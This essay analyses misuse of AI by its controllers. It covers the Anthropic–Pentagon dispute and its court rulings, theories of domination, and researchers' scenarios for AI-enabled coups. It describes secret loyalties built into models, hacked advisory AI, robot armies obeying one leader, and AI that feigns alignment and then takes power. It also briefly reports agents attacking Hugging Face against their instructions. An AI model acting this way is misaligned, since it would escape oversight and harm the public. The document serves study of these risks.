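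The department also denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If so, the restrictions would have had little practical effect on the department, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to impose them.

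Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" was a weaker limit than it sounded. Amodei told the department that AI changes what is possible with surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". One example he could have had in mind is the location data that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought without a warrant. Parnell may have been sincere in calling mass surveillance illegal, but the department's lawyers would have been the first, and perhaps the only, people to decide whether a particular programme counted as mass surveillance. Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it is the department's own policy and the department can rewrite it. An "all lawful uses" clause would have left the controller to set some of its own limits.

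Anthropic also denied wanting to command anyone. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Judge Lin found that the company could not see what the department asked Claude, and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. So the "veto" was a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

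Michael has since described the restrictions as much broader, saying on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. That is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that the company had given up every restriction except the two limits.

I̶t seems to follow that each side was right about the other.̶

Legality is a weak limit when the user of a system also interprets the law, but a private company has no better claim to decide what is allowed. Anthropic's next chief executive could drop both limits, or refuse to serve a government because of its politics. The strongest point in the company's favour is that the department could buy from someone else, but if only one company had a system good enough for the job, its refusal would work like a veto.

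### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute before her, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It argued instead that the company might poison a future version, although the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

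The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

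The wording of the second statute explains much of the difference. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation under the statute, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions and "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented because she believed the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

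The majority was reasonable to point out that a developer shapes what a model will refuse and that a customer cannot fully inspect the result. But this is true of every AI developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. A reading that covers all suppliers lets the department choose which of them to punish. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could now use a power associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

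The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force for now. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department, though the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

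Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. The designation itself was not misuse of AI, even if it was illegal, because the department acted against Anthropic with its purchasing power and not with an AI system.

### Freedom as non-domination

Each side complained mostly about the power the other would hold, and neither complaint depends on the other side having abused its power yet. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic objected in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

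In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit offered a theory of why such complaints make sense, arguing that freedom is the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master who never gives him an order. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly unfree, because everything he does depends on his master's permission. If freedom only meant that nobody interferes, the slave would be free for as long as the kindness lasted.

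For Pettit, interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the person who interferes to consider the interests of those affected. In later work he put more weight on whether those people control the power. A tax collector who applies a law that citizens can contest and change interferes with them but does not dominate them. Pettit's theory therefore condemns power, however great, only when the people under it cannot check it.

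Suppose one company has an AI system far more capable than any other and uses it only to develop medicines, which it sells at cost. Millions of people live longer as a result, and the company breaks no law and harms nobody. Under the definition, the company is not misusing the system.

Whether the company dominates them depends on whether it could turn the system to another use and whether anyone could stop it. It probably could repurpose the system, since researchers got a drug-design program to propose nerve agents just by making it reward toxicity instead of penalising it. If inspectors can see what the system is doing and a court can order the company to stop, the company's power is at least partly under control. But if the country relies so heavily on the medicines that no minister dares to challenge the company, or if the system could defeat any attempt to shut it down, everyone else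 depends on the company's goodwill. Hospitals would take care not to offend it, and a finance minister would hesitate to tax it.

### Does unused power harm anyone?

Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher, objects to Pettit's theory with the example of a gentle giant. The giant is strong and clever enough to rule the nearby villagers, but he has no wish to and goes to live alone in a cave. Kramer argues that the villagers are no less free because of him, since freedom depends on how likely other people are to interfere, and the giant almost certainly won't. The same could be true of the medicine company and its patients. Breaking up a company that is sure to behave well would cause deaths in order to cure a loss that no patient notices. If the company might behave badly, the ordinary idea of risk already explains why people should worry.

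Pettit objects to the view that only the likelihood of interference matters to freedom. On that view, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master until the master was less inclined to interfere. Yet needing to flatter his master to be safe seems to show how unfree he is. This is a good argument about slaves, whose masters know them and expect deference, but it is weaker for the giant, whom nobody has to flatter.

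The more practical reply is that companies change hands. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the medicine company comes under leaders who would abuse its power, and that the chance is the same every year. The probability that this happens at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − 0.02)<sup>n</sup>,

which comes to about 45% over 30 years. The 2% is invented, but the calculation shows why a small annual risk matters if the company's position is permanent. A company that could lose its lead in two years would present a risk of only about 4%.

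Kramer could accept all of this, because it is an argument about risk. He and Pettit disagree only about a controller who is certain to behave well, and no real company or government is certain to. For lawmakers, the argument from risk is usually enough. Under Pettit's theory, a controller with a clean record must also accept checks, because the kind master had a clean record too.

### What a law should target

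Defining misuse as breaking the law doesn't help lawmakers decide what the law should be. They have to consider harm or legitimate authority before deciding which acts to forbid. Bans work best when a legislature can describe an act precisely and outsiders can detect it. A ban on weapons that attack people without a human decision is a plausible candidate, although its drafters would have to specify how much a human must decide. A ban on "mass surveillance" is harder to enforce if the agency running the programme keeps it secret and interprets the term itself. The harm standard has a similar weakness, since people who don't know a system is watching them cannot sue. A surveillance ban needs an independent body with access to the agency's records.

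Judging misuse by whether the controller had legitimate authority favours laws that require certain procedures. A law could make an agency get outside approval before using AI on the whole population, and it could let a controller act first in an emergency if he reports it promptly and a court reviews it. But the Anthropic litigation shows that procedures protect people only if courts enforce them. Section 3252 required Hegseth to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and Judge Lin found nothing in the record to show which alternatives the department had considered. In the other case, the D.C. Circuit excused procedural failings because a proper process would not have changed the secretary's decision, according to Anthropic's petition as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reasoning,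 a hearing gives the least protection to people facing an official who has already made up his mind.

Non-domination supports a more demanding kind of law, which would stop anyone from gaining unchecked control. It might give outside inspectors a permanent right of access, or require more than one body to approve a change in what a system is for. Its drawbacks are greatest when the controller is benign, because it can slow down the medicine company as well as a tyrant. It is easiest to justify when the controller's power would be hard to undo, or when the controller could disable the courts that enforce every other rule, as in a coup carried out with AI. A government that can rewrite the statutes could get round a requirement that AI systems refuse illegal orders. Transferring the medicine company's system to a ministry would solve the problem only if a court or legislature could overrule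 the ministry.

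## How advanced AI could let a few people take or keep power

Rulers have always needed soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to produce what the state taxes, and any of these people could refuse. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused. The third-ranking official in the department then dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals caused an outcry that helped to end Nixon's presidency. Even when refusals don't block an order, they often delay it, draw public attention to it and damage the leader who gave it.

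In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse. The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. They acknowledge that this is far beyond the systems of 2025 but think it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to use it to seize power.

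### Why a coup needs other people

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. In episode 46 of his podcast AXRP, Filan asked Davidson how a coup works without AI. Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers caught up in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side and to avoid a bloodbath. The plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. They capture a radio station, announce their victory and occupy a few important buildings. Sometimes they call the senior commanders together, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support it.

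A simple model shows why this works. Suppose a commander thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. If he opposes it and it succeeds, he suffers a loss A, which may be his job or his life. If he joins it and it fails, he suffers a loss B. A commander who cares only about his own safety will join when

p × A > (1 − p) × B.

If the two losses are equal, he joins as soon as he thinks the coup is more likely than not to succeed, even if he prefers the old government. A small part of an army can therefore sometimes take over a country that most of the army would rather defend. In a mature democracy, however, soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution, so p starts close to zero and military coups are very rare. Plotters who win still need the rest of society. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back.

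A robot trained to obey one person would follow that person's orders in a coup regardless of which side was winning. Even neutral machines could help the plotters by not resisting them. Davidson thought a coup might succeed if 10% of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to the coup's leaders and the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

### Loyal machines, secret loyalties and exclusive access

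Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

An AI workforce could become loyal to one leader before anyone has planned a coup. In one scenario, an army hurries to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, and the president insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. Public scrutiny would probably push against this sort of loyalty, but a determined leader might still get his way, especially in wartime. The right rule is also hard to write, because a president has legitimate authority over the army, and in a constitutional crisis the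 courts and the president may disagree about what is legal.

A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. The authors think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. If AI systems did most of the company's research, the executive could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation without help from staff, and the compromised systems might eventually reach the army. The evidence for this danger is still thin. Researchers have trained models to conceal an aim, but the authors describe the deception as basic and easy to discover, and they think it would be very hard today to do the same to a prominent model unnoticed. Detection should also improve, but the authors worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, and less information about how a model was trained.

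Exclusive access means that a few people have capabilities that nobody else can match. To show how large the advantage could be, the authors cite an estimate by Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, that the biggest AI company will have enough computing power by 2030 for about 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between

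10<sup>23</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> ÷ 10<sup>13</sup> = 10<sup>10</sup>

copies of an expert, or between one million and ten billion. The range is enormous because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, and the assumption about efficiency may be wrong. But even a million expert advisers would be a formidable staff for one politician, particularly if his opponents had none.

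Some of these three factors are more dangerous on their own than others. Davidson told Filan that loyal military robots might be enough for a president to seize power, because the strategy would be too obvious to need a brilliant adviser. He was much less sure that exclusive access would be enough, and thought its most likely use would be to work out how to get loyal machines into the army.

### Three routes to power

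The most familiar route is a military coup. Davidson and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. With AI, the plotters might command robot units themselves or hack into units that belong to others. In one scenario, most of an army relies on the same AI system for strategic advice, and a few officers break into it and use it to tell every commander that the coup already has the army's support. This would serve the same purpose as Singh's captured radio station, but the message would come from a system the commanders already trusted.

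A company could also build its own armed force. Davidson and colleagues imagine one that automates its research, replaces its employees, earns trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of small drones and uses them against officials and military commanders. This has little precedent. Davidson cited the "banana republic", where an American fruit company arranged a military coup in a poor country to serve its own interests, but he knew of no arms manufacturer that had tried to take over its own country. Arms manufacturers need soldiers to use their weapons, and several manufacturers would have to conspire. Both obstacles would disappear if one company's AI designed and operated most of the weapons.

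An elected leader can take a slower route by removing the checks on his own power one at a time. Political scientists call this an executive coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. He also cites Hungary as a recent case of democratic decline. This is the most credible of the three routes because established democracies have resisted it less well than military coups, and a president already controls much of what he would need.

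### How a president could do it

Suppose a president wins a fair election in a country whose army has begun to use autonomous weapons. The following sequence combines several scenarios that Davidson has described, and at each stage someone can still stop the president.

1. Tension with a foreign rival grows, and the president asks for money to replace soldiers with robots. The legislature can refuse. It can also insist that several companies supply the robots and that no single person commands too many of them.
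2. The president tells the supplier to make the robots obey him without checking whether his orders are legal. The supplier can decline, as Anthropic declined the Department of Defense's terms, although a competitor may accept. A court can also rule against him. Davidson thinks that such an army would violate the spirit of the American Constitution but is not confident that the text forbids it.
3. Independent testers order the robots to do something plainly illegal, such as arresting a judge. If the robots obey, the testers can alert the legislature before the army deploys them. The president may cut the tests short and blame the foreign crisis.
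4. AI systems take over work in the prosecution service, the tax authority and the electoral commission, and the president dismisses officials who protest. Those officials can resign publicly, leak documents or go to court. Once they have gone, the president no longer needs their successors' consent, because the successors are machines.
5. A court declares the dismissals illegal and the president ignores it. Crowds fill the capital, and he orders the robots to send them home. Human commanders can still prevent this if they have enough troops of their own, or an off switch that the president does not control.
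6. The president postpones the next election. Unions call a general strike, but AI systems keep the power stations and government offices running. Foreign governments can impose sanctions, but hardly anyone inside the country can now remove him.

There might be little bloodshed. Davidson expects a president in this position would use no more force than he needed, because he would want people to keep treating him as legitimate.

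The people best placed to stop the president have the least evidence of what is happening. The legislature can end the plan with a vote at the first stage, but all it has seen by then is a request for defence spending. By the fifth stage the plan is obvious to everyone, but few people can still do anything about it. The president may not have had a plan at the beginning. Davidson and colleagues think that the most plausible offenders start with much more modest ambitions and that many would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. If so, obstacles at the early stages are worth having, even though a determined president could remove some of them, because they may prevent that opportunity.

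### Staying in power

Governments already have some of the tools a ruler would need to stay in power. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from many kinds of political system. China's Sharp Eyes programme connects more than 200 million cameras. In Xinjiang, a police platform combines camera footage, wifi data and checkpoint records to flag people as risky before they have done anything. The paper also gives examples from countries usually regarded as liberal democracies, including live facial recognition at protests in Britain and SyRI, a risk-scoring system the Dutch government used to look for welfare fraud. In the Dutch case, the courts could still restrain the government, and one ordered it to stop using SyRI in 2020.

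The examples show that governments use AI for surveillance, but not that it keeps them in office. Barez and colleagues take no position on whether AI is a central cause of the worldwide turn towards authoritarian politics, and they leave the power of private companies out of their study. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), gives a reason to doubt that surveillance keeps governments in office: people in China, the most digitally surveilled population in the world, still protest in the streets. PRIO acknowledges that surveillance may have prevented other protests, but there is no way to count them.

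One reason for the disappointing results may be a shortage of human labour. Suppose the police want to find 10,000 organisers in a population of 100 million, using a system that classifies 99% of people correctly. It will identify 9,900 of the organisers but also flag about a million people who have organised nothing. No police force can investigate so many suspects by hand, and arresting them all would anger a million families. An AI system that could read each suspect's messages and compare them with other records might narrow the list cheaply. Davidson and colleagues argue more generally that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce minor laws strictly against his opponents and nobody else. In a later study, summarised by Tech Policy Press, Sania, Ziosi and Barez found that AI can extend the reach of authoritarian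 practices, lower their cost and obscure who is responsible for them.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei projects these trends much further. He thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never said so. He also fears that AI companions could get to know people over years and "essentially" brainwash many of them with propaganda. The evidence for this kind of persuasion is much weaker than the evidence for surveillance. Davidson told Filan about an experiment in which AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum were, as he remembered it, more persuasive than nearly all of the human ones. But people visit that forum to have their minds changed, so the result is only weak evidence that AI could make someone love a dictator.

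A ruler might also stop needing the population's money and work. Economists and political scientists have long discussed a "resource curse", in which a government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to answer to taxpayers. Davidson and colleagues suggest that taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. The effect is not inevitable, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but it is more worrying for a country whose institutions are already weak. But oil states still need police officers, clerks and engineers, even if they hire them abroad. If AI did those jobs, a strike would achieve little, and the ruler could replace his own supporters as well as his enemies.

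Employees are a similar check on companies. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed as chief executive, and he returned within days. A company whose AI did the research would have much less reason to listen to such a threat, whether employees supported the chief executive or opposed him.

A ruler's death has also limited dictatorships, because a successor may have other ideas. Davidson and colleagues think a ruler could get around this limit by leaving AI systems in charge of carrying out his wishes. That would be an extreme form of entrenchment, the process by which power becomes difficult or impossible to undo. It is also their most speculative claim, because the AI systems would have to keep the same aims for generations, without anyone, including the ruler's heirs, managing to alter them.

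### Which controllers does Amodei fear?

Amodei ranks the possible offenders, putting the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines advanced AI, autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second. Third are undemocratic countries that have no frontier developers but do have large data centres, which their governments could seize. AI companies come fourth. He admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to include them, but notes that they have the data centres, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with hundreds of millions of users, though they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. In a podcast interview the following month, which Fortune (2026) reported, he said he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power a few companies had gained "almost overnight, almost by accident".

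Davidson and colleagues name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to stage a coup, but do not rank countries. They think company leaders pose the greatest risk of secret loyalties. Amodei's remedy is partly to give democracies better AI than their rivals. He wants to deny China advanced chips and supply democratic armies and intelligence agencies with AI, which also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. He may still be right about China, where the surveillance is real, but strengthening a democracy's army does little to protect it from a coup by its own commander-in-chief.

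Amodei writes that democracies normally have safeguards to stop their armies and intelligence agencies from turning on the public, but that AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round them. He particularly fears a drone army with too few "fingers on the button", and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may have to help oversee such weapons. He would also ban democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He proposes that AI companies publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Without a law to enforce them, these commitments would depend on the companies keeping their word.

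### Would rivals restore the balance?

If everyone has powerful AI, it is less obvious that anyone can use it to dominate the rest. Citizens could use it to expose propaganda, companies to repair their software and other countries to build drones of their own. Exclusive access therefore helps someone seize power only if he can act before the others catch up. Suppose that his lead lasts for a time L and that he needs a time T to turn it into control of a country. The lead is decisive only if

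T < L.

L is probably short, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released leading models in November 2026. But Amodei worries that the gap could widen once each generation of AI designs the next, because the company in front would improve fastest. METR's rough estimate that research at Anthropic had doubled in speed is consistent with this process having started, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is increasing its lead, since its rivals may be speeding up too.

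T could be long, especially for a company that has to build an army. Factories take years to build, weapons need testing, and neighbours notice both. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI could do more military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that robots could then build the weapons without human workers. They cite an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Yet a million brilliant engineers would have to wait for steel, chips and flight-test results. Davidson told Filan that a coup from a secret weapons factory depended on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence. The objection is strong against this route but weak against a president, because the state would buy the robots for him.

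Another shortcut is hacking. A small group with a large advantage in it could try to take over or disable weapons that an army already owns, in which case T might be days. Claude Mythos has made this easier to imagine because it can find and exploit software flaws with little human help, which lowers the number of skilled people such an attack would need. Mythos also gave Anthropic unusual authority. Limiting the first release to partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase was a sensible precaution, but it meant that a private company decided whose defences mattered most, with no public rules for choosing.

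Mythos is still a long way from making a coup possible, since no country has replaced its soldiers with robots that could be hacked. The model's main use so far has been defensive. Its history also supports the argument from diffusion, since by November OpenAI had its own restricted security model, GPT-6 Cyber. But Mythos does show that a developer can hold a capability with military uses for a while before most governments and companies have any defence against it.

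Even a lasting balance between AI powers might not protect the people who live under them. Amodei compares the danger to the rival empires of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, none of which can defeat the others although each crushes its own population. A dissident in one country gains nothing when a hostile government has equally good AI. Competition between companies at home offers more protection, but only if opposition parties, courts and journalists can use the products and the government cannot cut off their access. The diffusion of AI is therefore a good defence against a company that wants to seize a country or a country that wants to conquer the world, but a much weaker one against an elected leader, whose advantage comes from holding office.

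### Would somebody talk?

A conspiracy that needs hundreds of engineers and officers is likely to leak. Davidson and colleagues accept that whistleblowers restrain companies and governments today, but argue that automation gradually removes the people who could blow the whistle, until an executive can give an order that no other human sees. This argument is convincing for a fully automated company, but no such company exists. Until one does, people will still have to buy the computers and run the data centres, and they could notice a chief executive using a great deal of computing power for an unexplained project.

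Leaks also tend to come late. Edward Snowden revealed the American surveillance programme PRISM in 2013, about six years after it began. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's bulk interception of communications in 2018, but by then Parliament had passed a new law to authorise the practice. A leak that takes six years would come too late to stop a coup that takes one. The chance of exposure may still deter someone who is undecided.

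### Would the AI hand over the country?

An AI system that could seize a country for its controller might keep power for itself. Agents have attacked Hugging Face against their instructions, which is a reason to hesitate before trusting similar systems with an army. Davidson and colleagues agree that a leader is less likely to attempt a coup with AI that obviously does not pursue his aims. But if the AI only seemed to pursue them, he would go ahead, the coup might succeed, and the AI would then take power from him, which would be no better for everyone else.

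Reliable alignment would spare the leader that fate, but it would not prevent a coup. In the simplest version of the president's plan, the robots do exactly what he wants. Filan pointed out that the technology behind such a coup "is just alignment", and Davidson conceded that leaders would have one less reason to hold back if everyone knew alignment had been solved. Research that makes AI obey its controllers can therefore reduce the danger of loss of control while making a coup more tempting. Whether it is worthwhile on balance depends on which danger is greater and on who controls the AI.

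## Is misuse by controllers the greatest danger?

Whether misuse by controllers is the greatest danger of AI depends partly on what "greatest" means. It could mean the most probable danger, the most severe, the most neglected, or the most preventable. A danger can rank first by one of these measures and low by another.

Fraud by outsiders is far more probable than an AI-enabled coup, since criminals already use AI to imitate people's voices and faces. But a coup can ruin a whole country, whereas a fraud usually ruins a family or a company. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. By this definition, extinction and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove are both existential. Misuse by controllers can therefore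 be as severe as loss of control, but only in the most extreme cases. A coup in a single country would usually not even count as catastrophic, because only India and China have at least a tenth of the world's population.

It is harder to judge which danger is more neglected. Customers won't pay for an agent that ignores their instructions, so companies have a commercial reason to work on control. They have less commercial reason to build a model that refuses orders from their own chief executive, which suggests that misuse by controllers gets less attention. But companies have not prepared well for loss of control either. Grey and Segerie reproduce ratings from summer 2025 in which none of seven AI companies scored above a D for existential safety planning.

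Misuse by controllers may also be easier to reduce than loss of control, because societies have centuries of experience with constitutions, courts and audits, while nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a system more capable than its makers. But the people these checks would restrain are among those who would have to adopt them.

A legislature doesn't always need to decide which danger is greatest. It can require companies to guard their weights and also forbid them to build secret loyalties into their models. The ranking matters when money or political attention is short, or when a remedy for one danger makes another worse.

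### How better control changes the ranking

A simple model shows how the ranking can change as the technology improves. Let c be the chance that a powerful system stays under its controller's control. If it does, the controller's misuse causes a catastrophe with probability m. If it doesn't, the system causes one with probability u. The total risk is

R = c × m + (1 − c) × u,

where c × m is the part due to misuse and (1 − c) × u the part due to loss of control.

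Suppose that m is 0.1 and u is 0.6. (These numbers are invented, and only the way the result changes is of interest.) If control is as likely to fail as to hold, then

R = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35.

If engineers raise c to 0.95, then

R = 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.095 + 0.03 = 0.125.

Total risk has fallen by almost two-thirds, but the part due to misuse has nearly doubled, because the controller is now much more likely to have a working system to misuse. Misuse becomes the larger part when c × m is greater than (1 − c) × u, which happens when

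c > u ÷ (m + u) = 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 6/7,

or about 86%. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous controllers and uncontrolled systems are, and still disagree about which is the greater danger, because one of them expects engineers to solve the problem of control and the other does not.

Work on control remains worthwhile even as misuse makes up a growing share of the risk, because every increase in c lowers total risk as long as u is larger than m. But the growing share may be a reason to shift additional effort toward checks on controllers. With these numbers, raising c by one percentage point lowers total risk by half a point, whatever the value of c. Lowering m by one percentage point lowers total risk by half a point when c is 0.5, and by 0.95 of a point when c is 0.95. If the two improvements require the same resources, checks on controllers are as effective as work on control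 when c is 0.5 and almost twice as effective when c is 0.95.

The model leaves out outsiders and accidents, and it treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Someone who thinks loss of control would probably mean extinction, while people might one day overthrow a tyrant, should give loss of control more weight. At c = 0.95, loss of control is still the greater danger for anyone who considers it more than about three times as bad as misuse. The model also treats control as all or nothing, but control can be partial. OpenAI could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face but did not know it needed to.

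A more serious problem is that m and c may not be independent. Leaders might attempt more with a system they trust, so that m rises along with c. In the example, if better control raised m from 0.1 to more than about 0.34, the world would be in more danger than before. Misuse can also make control less likely to last, since a president who seizes power with robot soldiers may then lose it to the AI. In the model, that would count as a loss of control, even though the catastrophe began with human misuse.

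### A survey of 272 experts

No one has measured c, m or u, but researchers have asked experts about some of the underlying risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which panel members answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. The anonymity lets them change their minds without deferring to anyone's reputation. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

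The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030, each rating only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

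| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 7% |

The figures for concentration of power come from the 80 experts who said they knew about it. The 95% confidence interval for the 18% estimate runs from 12.1% to 24.8% and overlaps with the intervals for both risks ranked above it, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The whole panel also chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, and concentration of power ranked second, chosen by 23.5%.

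This is good evidence that many informed people regard concentration of power as one of the leading dangers. It is much weaker evidence about misuse by controllers, because the category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. One expert justified a high rating by pointing out that the ten largest companies make up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Another expected established AI companies to squeeze out start-ups. Neither outcome requires a controller to do anything unlawful or illegitimate. The study also groups government surveillance with disinformation campaigns, and autonomous weapons with criminals' malware. Misuse by controllers is therefore spread over at least three of the 24 risks, each of which also covers other things.

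Grey and Segerie instead classify concentration of power as a systemic risk, meaning one that no single actor intended. That definition fits a market that gradually comes to depend on one supplier, but not a president who plans a coup.

The scale of harm is another problem. A financial loss of more than $100 billion, more than a million deaths, or the global collapse of democracy each counted as catastrophic. An authoritarian takeover that destroyed one country's democratic institutions would probably have counted only as "severe", one level down. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. An expert who was sure that AI would lead to a coup in a medium-sized democracy, but expected no wider effects, could have given catastrophe a low probability.

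The accuracy of the percentages is also doubtful. The experts know about AI risk but have no record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record. Participants in forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe far more strictly, for instance as 800 million deaths, put its probability by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. The difference in definitions explains some of this gap, but how much is unknown.

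Several rounds of consultation can clear up misunderstandings, but they don't make up for the lack of past cases. Insurers can estimate how often houses catch fire because many have, whereas no country has yet fallen to an AI-enabled coup. The panel also finished its work months before the attack on Hugging Face, and might well estimate the risk from AI that pursues its own goals differently today.

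Despite these problems, the experts' views on remedies suggest that the risk from concentration of power may be harder to reduce than the risk from competitive races. They thought pragmatic measures would reduce the probability of catastrophe by more than half for competitive races, but by only about two-fifths for concentration of power. One expert called concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. The comparison is weak evidence, however, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, and each expert could imagine a different set.

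For nearly all the risks, the panel assigned the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. That is sensible for fraud or bioterrorism, where these organisations have the expertise and authority to protect everyone else, but for misuse by controllers it means relying on some of the potential offenders. One expert suggested that developers could set up a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police one another and set minimum safety standards. This might slow a dangerous race, but it would also let the companies that control the most powerful systems write their own rules.

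### What the public argument is about

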